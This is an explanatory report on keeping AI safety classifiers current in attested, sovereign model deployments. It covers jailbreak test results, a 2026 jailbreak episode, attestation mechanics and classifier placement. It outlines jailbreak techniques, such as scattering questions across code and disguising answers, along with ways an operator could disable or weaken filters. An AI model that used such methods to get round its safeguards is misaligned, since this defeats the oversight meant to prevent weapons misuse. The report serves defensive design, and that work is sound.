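# Keeping safety classifiers current on attested partner and sovereign deployments

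## Attested deployments and the safety classifiers inside them

An AI model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies them has the model. To prevent copying, developers of the strongest systems have mostly kept the weights to themselves and sold access through a cloud service. But many customers would rather run the model on machines they control, next to data they do not want to send away. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips involved, has published a reference architecture meant to satisfy both sides.

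An attested deployment is a model service that runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and must prove what software it runs before it receives keys or data. A TEE is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates. The machine's operator cannot read the memory inside it, and the hardware can prove what software started there. *Attestable Audits* (2025) likens a TEE to a small, shielded computer inside a computer. An attested deployment is sovereign when a government has legal and operational control of it, and some sovereign deployments have no outside network connection.

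Weights are not all that a developer has to send. A strong model normally runs with safety classifiers, which have to travel with it.

### What a safety classifier does

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get an answer anyway. A safety classifier is a further barrier, a smaller model that runs alongside the main model and blocks dangerous prompts or outputs.

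*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety classifiers that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote plain-language rules for what the model may and may not discuss, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One reads the prompt. The other reads the reply as the main model writes it, updates a score at every token (a word or piece of a word), and cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers.

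Two families of attack still got through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe prompts that scatter a forbidden question among the functions of a computer program for the model to reassemble, and prompts that make the model disguise its answer, with chemical reagents renamed as food flavourings. A filter that reads only the reply misses the disguise, so their new classifier reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, roughly half the rate for the older pair (13 in 695,000).

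To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues then added a linear probe as a first stage. The probe takes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. It screens all traffic and passes on only exchanges that look suspicious. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the finished system, no tester found a jailbreak that worked across all the target questions. These are the developer's own tests, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to keep inventing new methods.

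The developer ships a safeguard build, which is a specific release of the classifier weights, thresholds, rules and the code that runs them. A fault in any of these can let harmful content through. During Sharma and colleagues' tests, one participant seemed to have beaten the classifiers, but the cause was the surrounding code, which had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the reply. Thresholds need the same care, since loosening them weakens the filter even if the classifier itself is unchanged.

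Developers keep the classifier build separate from the main model's weights so that they can replace one without changing the other. Sharma and colleagues made this flexibility a design requirement. When a new threat appears, the team edits the written rules, generates new examples and trains new classifiers. Classifiers are also comparatively small and can largely be reused across models. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers guarding two different Claude models and judged that the choice of guarded model hardly affected the result. Their probe is an exception because it reads the activations of one particular model and is therefore tied to that model.

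The classifiers have to run on the operator's machines, beside the model. A developer could in principle host them itself and route the customer's traffic through them, but that would send every prompt off site, which the customer was trying to avoid.

### The developer, the operator, the customer and the hardware vendor

According to NVIDIA, the biggest risk to the developer, who owns the model, is that the infrastructure owner steals the weights. Misuse is a second risk, and encrypting the weights does not prevent it, because anyone who can switch off the classifiers can use the model without them, even if they never see the weights.

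The operator runs the machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), describes the operator as wanting to host the service while assuring everyone else that it cannot look inside. The operator also has to keep the service running, and any update it has not tested puts that at risk.

The customer supplies the data and, in NVIDIA's architecture, decides which inputs enter, where outputs go and what anyone may log. Customers usually fear a leak, but classifiers raise other concerns. A classifier reads every prompt, so a customer with secret work will want to know that it only blocks and does not, for example, report back to the developer. It can also block legitimate work, since a government laboratory that studies defences against chemical weapons asks many of the questions the classifier is meant to stop.

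Attested deployments all depend on the hardware vendor. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the company fuses into each GPU at manufacture and never exposes to software. If such a key leaks, or the chip has a flaw, an attacker may be able to forge the proofs that everyone else relies on, which would badly damage the vendor's reputation.

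One body can hold two roles, as when a ministry with its own data centre is both operator and customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for the worst case, in which each party treats the others as possible attackers and an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

### From start-up to a loaded model

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, gave standard names to the roles in this kind of proof. Their document, RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most of the internet's technical standards, and one of its use cases is the release of a key to a protected machine learning model. The machine that has to prove itself is the Attester. The Verifier checks the proof. The Relying Party acts on the Verifier's answer, and here that is the service holding the key to the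 weights. The hardware vendor is the Endorser, because it vouches for the chip. The steps run in this order:

1. The TEE starts. The operator launches it, the hardware encrypts its memory, and debugging features stay off. The model's weights sit outside in encrypted form, useless for the moment.
2. The hardware measures the software. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of loaded software or configuration, recorded by the hardware; a hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. Measuring goes in stages. Code in permanent memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can do the same for the application.
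3. The machine sends a signed report, which the RFC calls Evidence. It contains the measurements and a temporary public key made inside the TEE, and the hardware signs the whole. It also answers a fresh random challenge, so that nobody can replay an old report.
4. The Verifier appraises the Evidence. It uses the vendor's Endorsement to check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. Then it applies an appraisal policy, the rules for comparing the Evidence with reference values. A reference value is a measurement or version that somebody has told the Verifier to accept. The comparison may be a test for an exact match, but the RFC permits any other sort.
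5. The key service receives the Verifier's answer, the Attestation Result, and applies a policy of its own. If that is satisfied too, key release follows: the service hands over the key that decrypts the weights, locked with the temporary public key from step 3 so that only this TEE can open it.
6. The model loads. The TEE decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and begins to answer requests. NVIDIA calls the exchange "typically a one-time startup event".

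The Verifier and the Relying Party can be a single service. In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key management system both checks the attestation report and releases the key. Whether or not the roles are combined, whoever writes the policy has much of the power. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), an early sketch of the company's own system, has the keyserver determine what counts as trusted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone allowed to edit the decryption policy can technically decrypt the model. That person can also choose which safety classifier runs in front of the model.

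### Build 41 and build 42

In this invented case, a government data centre runs a licensed model. The government operates the machines and its agencies use the service, so it is both operator and customer. The developer runs the Verifier and the key service, both of which the data centre can reach over a network. The model runs with safeguard build 41, whose measurement is on the Verifier's list.

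Then someone finds a jailbreak that defeats build 41. The developer trains its classifiers on the attack and releases build 42, which blocks it.

Suppose the measurement covers the classifier's files directly, which is one of several ways to record them. Build 42 may differ from build 41 by only a few numbers in one probe, but its hash is entirely different. When the data centre installs build 42, restarts, and sends its report, the Verifier finds a measurement that is not on the list, so no key arrives and the model does not load. If the staff reinstall build 41, the model loads again.

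Until someone changes the list, the Verifier passes the filter that attackers have beaten and rejects the one that stops them. Adding build 42 to the list is not enough, because build 41 remains on it and a machine that started with build 41 yesterday already has its key.

### Why the two pull against each other

A safety classifier can become outdated even when attestation works as intended. Attestation establishes that a machine is running the expected software, which people have examined beforehand. This favours software that stays the same, because auditors can read the source code once, every party can rebuild the program and compare results, and the list of accepted values stays short. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a generic program inside the TEE that loads and runs whatever model it receives and "might not require frequent changes". But a classifier that never changes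 becomes less effective as attackers learn to get around it.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for key-release rules proposed by the company OPAQUE. In its example, a key service receives two requests that differ only in the reported measurement of the serving software. The service releases the key for the approved measurement and refuses the other because it is not on the accepted list. The refused measurement represents modified software, but the service cannot tell whether the modification was sabotage or a repair. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chip. The demonstration therefore shows how the rule works but not how well the hardware enforces it.

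Conversely, an approved measurement identifies software but does not show that it is safe, as the Agentic AI Foundation article states. Build 41, for example, produces the same valid report the day after the jailbreak as it did the day before.

Running a safety classifier inside the TEE prevents the operator from replacing it with an older build or bypassing it, but each new build then changes what somebody has to approve. Anthropic avoided this problem for most of its inference software by keeping it outside the TEE. Only a small trusted loader handles the decrypted data, so engineers can change the rest freely without endangering confidentiality. The same approach would not protect a classifier, because the operator controls everything outside the TEE.

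Anthropic has briefly mentioned a possible middle course, in which the loader would run the model only on requests that carry a safety classifier's signature. It said more capable models might one day require this, but did not work out the details. Under this design, the loader could stay the same for a long time, though someone would still have to tell it which classifier's signature to accept, and to stop accepting build 41's.

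LLM gateways, which pass an application's requests to one of several model providers, face a milder form of this problem. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) notes that no useful gateway can freeze all its routing choices into one measured image. It proposes running an attested program in a TEE and letting the routes vary within rules that the operator and the client each set. The client helps write these rules and has reason to want them kept. In a sovereign deployment, by contrast, the operator and the customer may be the same government, and the rule restricts what that government can ask.

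## How often classifiers need replacing, and how quickly

Safety classifiers appear to stay effective for weeks or months rather than years, so a developer and an operator have little time to approve each new build. Some of the evidence comes from tests in which Anthropic offered bounties to people who could break successive versions of its classifiers. The rest comes from the summer of 2026, when the company shipped three revisions of the safeguards on one family of models within twelve weeks.

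### How long a classifier holds out under attack

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. To look for them, Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for one method that would get detailed answers to them. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question and graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

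A classifier can look strong by refusing too much, so the researchers set a threshold for the first three systems in the table at which the classifier would flag 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Work needed to find them | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 27 hours on average for the four universal jailbreaks | 0.073% |
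| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 100 hours for the one universal jailbreak | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence, a cheap one first | 5 | 569,000 | 33 hours on average | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 30 hours | 0.050% |

Serious breaks became rarer with each version, but a tester who managed one still needed only about a working week. The attack on the final system was the only one found in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, or about 43 weeks of full-time work for one person. A model on public sale can attract that much attention in a day. Results also depended heavily on who did the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak against the third system, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

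A classifier that tests well at launch may still need replacing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme for the 2025 version found only one universal jailbreak. Further testing was needed to expose two families of attack, one that splits a question into pieces and one that disguises the answer. The replacement came out about a year after the original.

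Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive much weaker answers than the model normally gives. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that someone will find a jailbreak that reduces performance less.

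### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon Web Services offered Fable 5 the same day, including through Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers (AWS, 2026). In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

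Problems arose within three days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers an early claim by a hacker, which Anthropic rejected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the Amazon work and on 12 June placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

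Anthropic then trained a new classifier on the behaviour that the Amazon researchers had described. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks their technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic gives no figure for the variations an attacker would try next.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back online on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the situation as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

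Amazon's cloud kept pace, with Fable 5 working on Bedrock by 1 July. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by its chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, promised the model "starting tomorrow", and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed on 1 July that it worked. Customers of Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon after AWS customers did. When Google Cloud added another Claude model, it told developers that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". The release notes for Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) date that other model's arrival to 30 June, although they have no entry for Fable 5's return between then and mid-August.

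The retraining took at most 19 days, since that period also included talks with the government and its tests of the result. But the figure makes the process look better than it would be on a deployment Anthropic doesn't control. Anthropic controlled this service and had switched it off, so nobody could use the old filter while the new one was being prepared. An operator with the model on its own machines could have kept running the old build throughout, and for some time after the fix was ready.

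The next two revisions loosened the filters. On 7 August Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, a successor model, with cybersecurity classifiers that interrupt less and allow users to search for software vulnerabilities. Only the July revision responded to a jailbreak, so an operator who skipped it would have kept a filter with a known hole. Skipping the August revision would have left the filter stricter than necessary. A site that approved new builds once a quarter could have missed all three revisions.

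### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic complied with the order but considered the jailbreak minor. When it repeated the Amazon researchers' work, it found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic's explanation relies on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A weak jailbreak may therefore get some of the probably harmless requests past the classifiers without unlocking anything dangerous, and Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in that category. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion and bases it on its own testing, though it reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,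 part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

The government and the company had no common scale on which to compare their judgments. After the model's return Anthropic published a draft of one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

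- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the score here is zero, scoring stops.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
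- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published method earns the full score, and one that a trusted finder keeps secret can score zero.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with others that are still open, but they may never lower it.

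Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a very serious software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique also gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, so it would presumably be rated CJS-0. Yet it led to 19 days without the model.

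A score can also change after the finding. If somebody posts a secret jailbreak online, its discoverability jumps, and a fix that could have waited for the next scheduled release becomes urgent. Capability gain tends to fall as rival models improve. An operator who agreed to install fixes on a timetable set by severity would therefore need the current score.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic has promised to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The company is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it accepts reports through HackerOne, where researchers submit security flaws.

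Under this promise, the deadline runs from when Anthropic confirms the severity, and the company sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. The deadline is for starting a response, and Anthropic gives no date for finishing one. For lower severity levels, it says only that it will match its response to the severity, and the draft scale attaches no deadline to any level.

AWS says Anthropic has "SLAs" (service-level agreements) for dealing with reported issues. These agreements normally promise a measurable standard, such as a fix within a set number of hours, but neither company's post contains such a number. AWS also makes no commitment of its own about how soon a new classifier reaches Bedrock.

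Anthropic has also told the US government that it will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently. This could help a sovereign deployment, because another part of the same government may already have examined the new build by the time it arrives. It could also slow the fix if the site's operators insist on seeing the test results before installing the build.

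Anthropic does not say what counts as a preliminary mitigation. A wider safety margin is an obvious candidate, since the company can adjust the margin and changing a threshold is much faster than training a classifier.

### What an update can change

An update may touch only part of a safeguard build. The Fable revisions and the work of Cunningham and colleagues supply examples of each kind of change:

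- New classifier weights come from retraining, as with the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic built in June.
- The written rules behind the training data decide what counts as harmful, and Anthropic rewrote them for August's biology update.
- Thresholds set the size of the safety margin. In a system with two stages they also decide how much traffic goes on to the second. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested sent on about 5.5 percent.
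- The formula that combines scores can change without any retraining. That same system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's.
- Routing decides what happens to a blocked request. In the benchmark tests of Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 took over the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 the biology ones.

Routing blocked requests to another model would be harder in an attested deployment. Anthropic can do it because it runs several models side by side. A government site would also have to host the fallback models, each with its own weights to protect and keys to release. A site licensed for only one model has to refuse blocked requests, so a mistaken block hurts its users more than users of the public service, who at least get an answer from a weaker model.

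### Why an operator might prefer to wait

When Anthropic announced the classifier that brought Fable 5 back, it acknowledged that the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no percentage. The later revisions give some idea of how many harmless requests that summer's filters were blocking.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the correction, which took several weeks. The company rewrote the rules, consulted internal and external experts, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. The number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model then dropped by about 85 percent. Most of the earlier fallbacks presumably came from patients asking about lab results, students, and others with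 no interest in weapons.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool, around 60 percent less often. In the same announcement, it also describes the 60 percent as a fall in false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows searches for vulnerabilities the earlier filter blocked, so the figure is weaker evidence of better accuracy than it first appears.

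The two episodes suggest that emergency fixes tend to block too much. Anthropic widened what it blocked in under three weeks, with a government waiting, and then took two months to narrow it again. An operator who installs every urgent build on the day it appears will also get the worst of the false positives.

More accurate classifiers can ease the conflict. The first generation raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, while the final system of January 2026 refused 0.05 percent of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop. The drop is smaller when measured against the separate prompt and reply classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested for comparison, which refused 0.073 percent. The two-classifier system that preceded the final one refused even fewer, 0.036 percent, but was easier to break. These comparisons are rough because the classifiers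 guarded different models.

An average refusal rate over all traffic also hides which users are refused most often. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Such requests are a small share of traffic on a public service but may be most of the work in a chemical-defence laboratory, so a filter that refuses one request in 2,000 elsewhere could refuse far more there.

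The operator could test a new classifier in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic without blocking anything, so engineers can count what it would have refused. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 before relying on it. Anthropic could do this because the traffic passed through its own service. It cannot read the prompts at an attested site, so the operator or the customer would have to run the trial and share the totals. If the trial also took a month, the old classifier would keep making the decisions during that time, and any hole the new one was meant to close would stay open.

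## How attestation ties a deployment to an exact build

When build 42 reached the invented data centre, the Verifier rejected it because its hash was not on the list. How much software one hash covers depends on the processor and on where the engineers put the classifier. If they build the classifier into the machine's disk image, changing a single threshold requires restarting the whole service. If they load it afterwards as a file, they can replace it while the model keeps running, but the Verifier then needs more than one number to identify the classifier in use.

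### What the processor measures

Servers mostly isolate whole virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, using either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The operator controls the hypervisor, the program that creates the virtual machines, so both are designed on the assumption that the hypervisor may be hostile.

On AMD chips a separate core called the Secure Processor does the measuring. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* sets out the procedure as Contrast uses it. Contrast is the company's product for running containers (programs packaged with their files) inside protected virtual machines. The hypervisor hands over the new machine's starting memory one page at a time. With each page the Secure Processor updates a running hash, the launch digest:

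new digest = hash(old digest, page, description of the page)

Each digest feeds into the next, so the final one depends on every byte handed over and the order the pages arrived in. That final digest is fixed once the hypervisor finishes the launch, and the Secure Processor puts it into every attestation report.

Contrast's launch digest covers the operating system's kernel, the kernel's command line, and a small temporary file system used for starting up. Classifier weights are usually too large to pass in this way, so they sit on a disk that the digest commonly covers indirectly. Engineers hash every block of the disk, then hash the hashes until they have a single root hash, which they write into the command line. The kernel checks each block against that root whenever it reads one.

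Suppose build 42 differs from build 41 in one byte, a digit in a threshold. The disk block containing that digit gets a new hash, which changes the root hash, then the command line that contains the root hash, and then the launch digest. About half the bits in the 48-byte digest flip, as they would if the engineers had replaced the whole operating system, and the digest no longer matches the Verifier's list.

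AMD's hardware can also stop a mismatched machine before any Verifier is involved. The hypervisor can supply an "ID block" stating the expected launch digest, and the Secure Processor aborts start-up if the real digest differs. This catches mistakes, but a dishonest operator could supply an ID block matching whatever software it wants to run, so the remote check is still necessary.

A trusted party can sign the ID block, and the attestation report then contains a hash of the signer's public key. A Verifier could accept anything signed with that key, but it would then have to trust whoever signs. Edgeless Systems did not want anyone, including itself, to have that power over Contrast. Its software uses the same fixed signature for every ID block and derives a public key for which that signature is valid. Nobody has the matching private key, and a new launch digest produces a new public key,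 so the key hash in the report is also tied to an exact build.

Intel's TDX also hashes the starting memory, and it stores the result in a register called MRTD. It then provides four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which software can extend after the start:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the new item)

Software inside the virtual machine can add to a runtime register but cannot reset it without a restart. By convention, the first three registers record the firmware's settings, the kernel, and the kernel's command line and start-up files, leaving RTMR3 for applications. AMD's SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so engineers who need them usually add a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most PCs. The Verifier then has to trust that software as well.

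Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the protected area has to include the GPU, because large models run on GPUs. An NVIDIA GPU produces its own signed report, which covers the GPU's firmware, including the parts that the driver loads. NVIDIA publishes the expected values for each driver version. The report does not cover data that a service later copies into the GPU's memory, so the evidence of which classifier is running has to come from the CPU's side, even if the classifier does all its calculations on the GPU.

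The Verifier must also confirm that the two reports come from the same machine, because an operator could send a genuine CPU report from one machine with a genuine GPU report from another. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a framework that combines CPU and GPU attestation and keeps a tamper-proof log of the software. The paper tests an open-source prototype on Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU with an eight-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. For each request, the framework added a single-digit percentage to the time the GPU spent running the model, excluding the overhead of the protected hardware, which the paper measures separately.

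### Exact matching in services that use it

An exact-match policy accepts a measurement only if it equals a value on the policy's list. A policy could instead accept a range of versions, but measurements are hashes, which have no order, so the builds would first need version numbers.

Phala's *Private Inference* describes a commercial service that lets its customers do the matching. Before sending any data, the customer's program requests fresh evidence from the TDX hardware and checks it locally. Customers can also "pin" a set of accepted hashes in advance, in which case the program confirms that the running release matches one of them. Without pinning, the program can still confirm that the hardware is genuine, but it has no list to check the release against.

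*Is private inference real yet?*, an assessment of such services, describes what happens to a customer who does pin. NEAR AI, one of the providers, records each new release hash on a public blockchain. Hermes, a client program, has the accepted hash fixed in its code. After NEAR AI changes a release, Hermes blocks the service until the Hermes maintainers review the new hash and add it, so Hermes users cannot reach the service even though it is running. The invented data centre had the same problem with build 42, but its users could fall back on build 41.

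The same assessment also shows that an exact match can mislead. In May 2026 it found that a group of Phala models ran on development images that let the operator log in remotely. The measurement covered the start-up script that set up this login, so attestation worked correctly and a customer who had pinned that release would have got a perfect match. The assessment concludes that "No client-side check can close this". With that access, an operator could presumably switch off a classifier after the machine had passed attestation.

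The measurement also has to cover thresholds and other settings. If the operator supplies the blocking threshold at start-up and no hash covers it, the operator can raise the threshold until the classifier blocks nothing, and every measurement will still match.

### Four places to put the classifier

The simplest arrangement is to build the classifier into the machine image with everything else. When build 42 is ready, the engineers make a new image and the Verifier needs a new launch digest. Every machine then has to restart, attest, obtain the key again, and decrypt and load the main model. At a site with one or two machines, this causes an outage. The advantage is that the Verifier can identify the classifier a machine started with from a single value.

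A new image digest is less helpful to reviewers because it doesn't show whether anything besides the classifier has changed. The build tools may have picked up a newer version of an unrelated library, for example. To be sure, reviewers have to rebuild both images from source and compare the contents. If every update requires this review and an outage, operators will want to combine several updates into one, so an urgent classifier fix may have to wait for unrelated changes.

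A separate container makes the change easier to see. The machine image then includes only the software that starts containers, and a policy lists the digests of the containers that software may start. The hypervisor in Contrast passes a hash of this policy to the Secure Processor at launch, and the hash appears in the report in a field called HOST_DATA. When build 42 replaces build 41, the launch digest stays the same and HOST_DATA changes. A reviewer with both versions of the policy can see that only one line differs.

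The hypervisor can set HOST_DATA only at launch, so changing the policy on AMD hardware requires launching a new virtual machine. Engineers can avoid restarting the main model by running the classifier in its own virtual machine. The two machines then have to attest to each other, and the main model's software has to stop answering whenever the classifier is missing. The Verifier also has to trust the software in the image to enforce the policy, but it has already measured that software.

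A container can also keep the classifier secret. In Red Hat's design, the protected machine may fetch an encrypted container image only after attestation succeeds. If a developer ships its classifier this way, the operator never gets a readable copy. Anyone with such a copy could test jailbreaks against it offline, as many times as they liked, without the developer noticing.

The linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues use is poorly suited to running on a separate machine, because the service would have to send the main model's activations to that machine while the model writes. It is easier for the main model's software to load the probe as a small file of numbers.

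That leads to the data file, the arrangement that allows the fastest updates on the operator's machines. It is a design on paper, assembled from standard parts, and an update would go like this:

1. The machine starts with a small loader. The launch measurement covers the loader's code and the public key it uses to check manifests.
2. The loader fetches build 42 and its manifest, a signed list of the files in the build and their hashes. Who should hold the signing key is a question of its own.
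3. The loader checks the signature, hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest.
4. It extends a runtime register with the hash of the manifest and adds an entry to a log.
5. It loads the new classifier, sends new requests to it, and removes the old one from memory.

Nothing restarts, and the main model stays loaded. But the final register value depends on the machine's history. Suppose the engineers reserve one register for safeguard builds. A machine that loads build 41 and later build 42 ends up with a different value from a machine that starts with build 42, although both now run the same classifier. If there are four builds, and machines can skip builds but never go back, the register can hold 15 different values, eight of them on machines running the newest build.

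The log solves this because the machine sends it along with the signed register value, and the Verifier can recompute the chain of hashes from its entries. If the result equals the register value, nobody has altered the log, and the Verifier can compare the last entry with its list of accepted builds. The Verifier then needs only four reference values for four builds.

Some assurance is still lost. The Verifier's latest evidence shows build 41 until the machine attests again, which may not be until its next restart. The register also records that the loader read the new files, but the loader's code determines whether every request now passes through the new classifier and whether the old one is gone. An error in that code could leave build 41 in use while the log ends with build 42. Reviewers therefore have to examine the loader closely, but only when it changes.

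A data file also cannot carry every kind of update. New weights, thresholds and rules are data, but a new way of combining scores or a change in how the software handles a blocked request may need new code, which belongs in the measured image or in a container. Engineers can reduce such cases by writing the loader to accept formulas and routing rules as data too, but the more the input can control, the more a reviewer has to consider.

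The last option is for the developer to run the classifier as a service outside the measured environment. The site sends each exchange to the developer and waits for a verdict. The developer can replace build 41 everywhere at once without changing any measurement at the site, and no operator can keep using an old filter. But the site needs a network connection, its prompts leave the premises, and the customer gets no evidence of which classifier checked them. The measured software also has to withhold every answer that lacks a verdict, since otherwise the operator could block the connection and use the model unfiltered.

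The developer could reassure customers by running the classifier in its own TEE and letting them check the measurements. Like the Hermes maintainers, the customers would then have a new hash to examine after every update.

| Where the classifier is | What an update changes | What the Verifier sees | Restart | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine image | The whole image | A new launch digest | The whole virtual machine, including the main model | None about what started, but a reviewer cannot tell from the digest what changed |
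| Separate container | One digest in the policy | The same launch digest and a new policy hash | The classifier's container, and on AMD the virtual machine around it | The Verifier relies on measured software to enforce the policy |
| Data file | The file and its signed manifest | The same launch digest and a new log entry, at the next attestation | None | The Verifier relies on the loader to record each file and to use the newest one |
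| Developer's service | Nothing at the site | Nothing new | None at the site | Prompts leave the site, and the customer cannot check the classifier |

### Counting the reference values

The length of the Verifier's list also depends on where the engineers put the classifier. Suppose a partner upgrades its cloud in stages, so its machines run three versions of the virtual machine's firmware and two versions of the GPU driver. Suppose also that four safeguard builds are in use, which is realistic because Fable 5's launch classifiers and the three revisions of summer 2026 would make four.

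If one launch digest covers everything, each combination has its own hash. The Verifier needs 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 reference values. If the firmware, the driver and the safeguard build each have a separate measurement, it needs 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. (Both counts leave out the values that NVIDIA publishes for the GPU's own report.)

Moving only the classifier out of the image gets most of the benefit. The image then has 3 × 2 = 6 possible digests, and the four safeguard builds bring the total to 10.

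The difference grows with each release. A fifth safeguard build adds six hashes to the combined list, or one value if each component is listed separately. A third GPU driver adds twelve hashes or one value. Withdrawing build 41 means finding and deleting six hashes in the combined list. If somebody overlooks one, machines with that combination of firmware and driver can keep using the broken filter. If somebody forgets to add a hash for build 42, machines with the missing combination cannot load the model.

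The longer list has the advantage that each of its 24 entries describes a complete system someone could have tested. The list of nine accepts the same 24 combinations, whether or not anyone has tested them, and lets an operator pair a new environment with old classifier weights. The developer can add rules, such as requiring a particular driver with build 43, but the rules again make the policy harder to check.

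The values must also come from the same machine at the same time. On Intel hardware, one signed report contains both the launch register and the runtime registers, so the CPU's values meet this requirement. The GPU's values come in a separate report, so the Verifier depends on the kind of combined attestation that *OpenPcc* provides.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI run their checks

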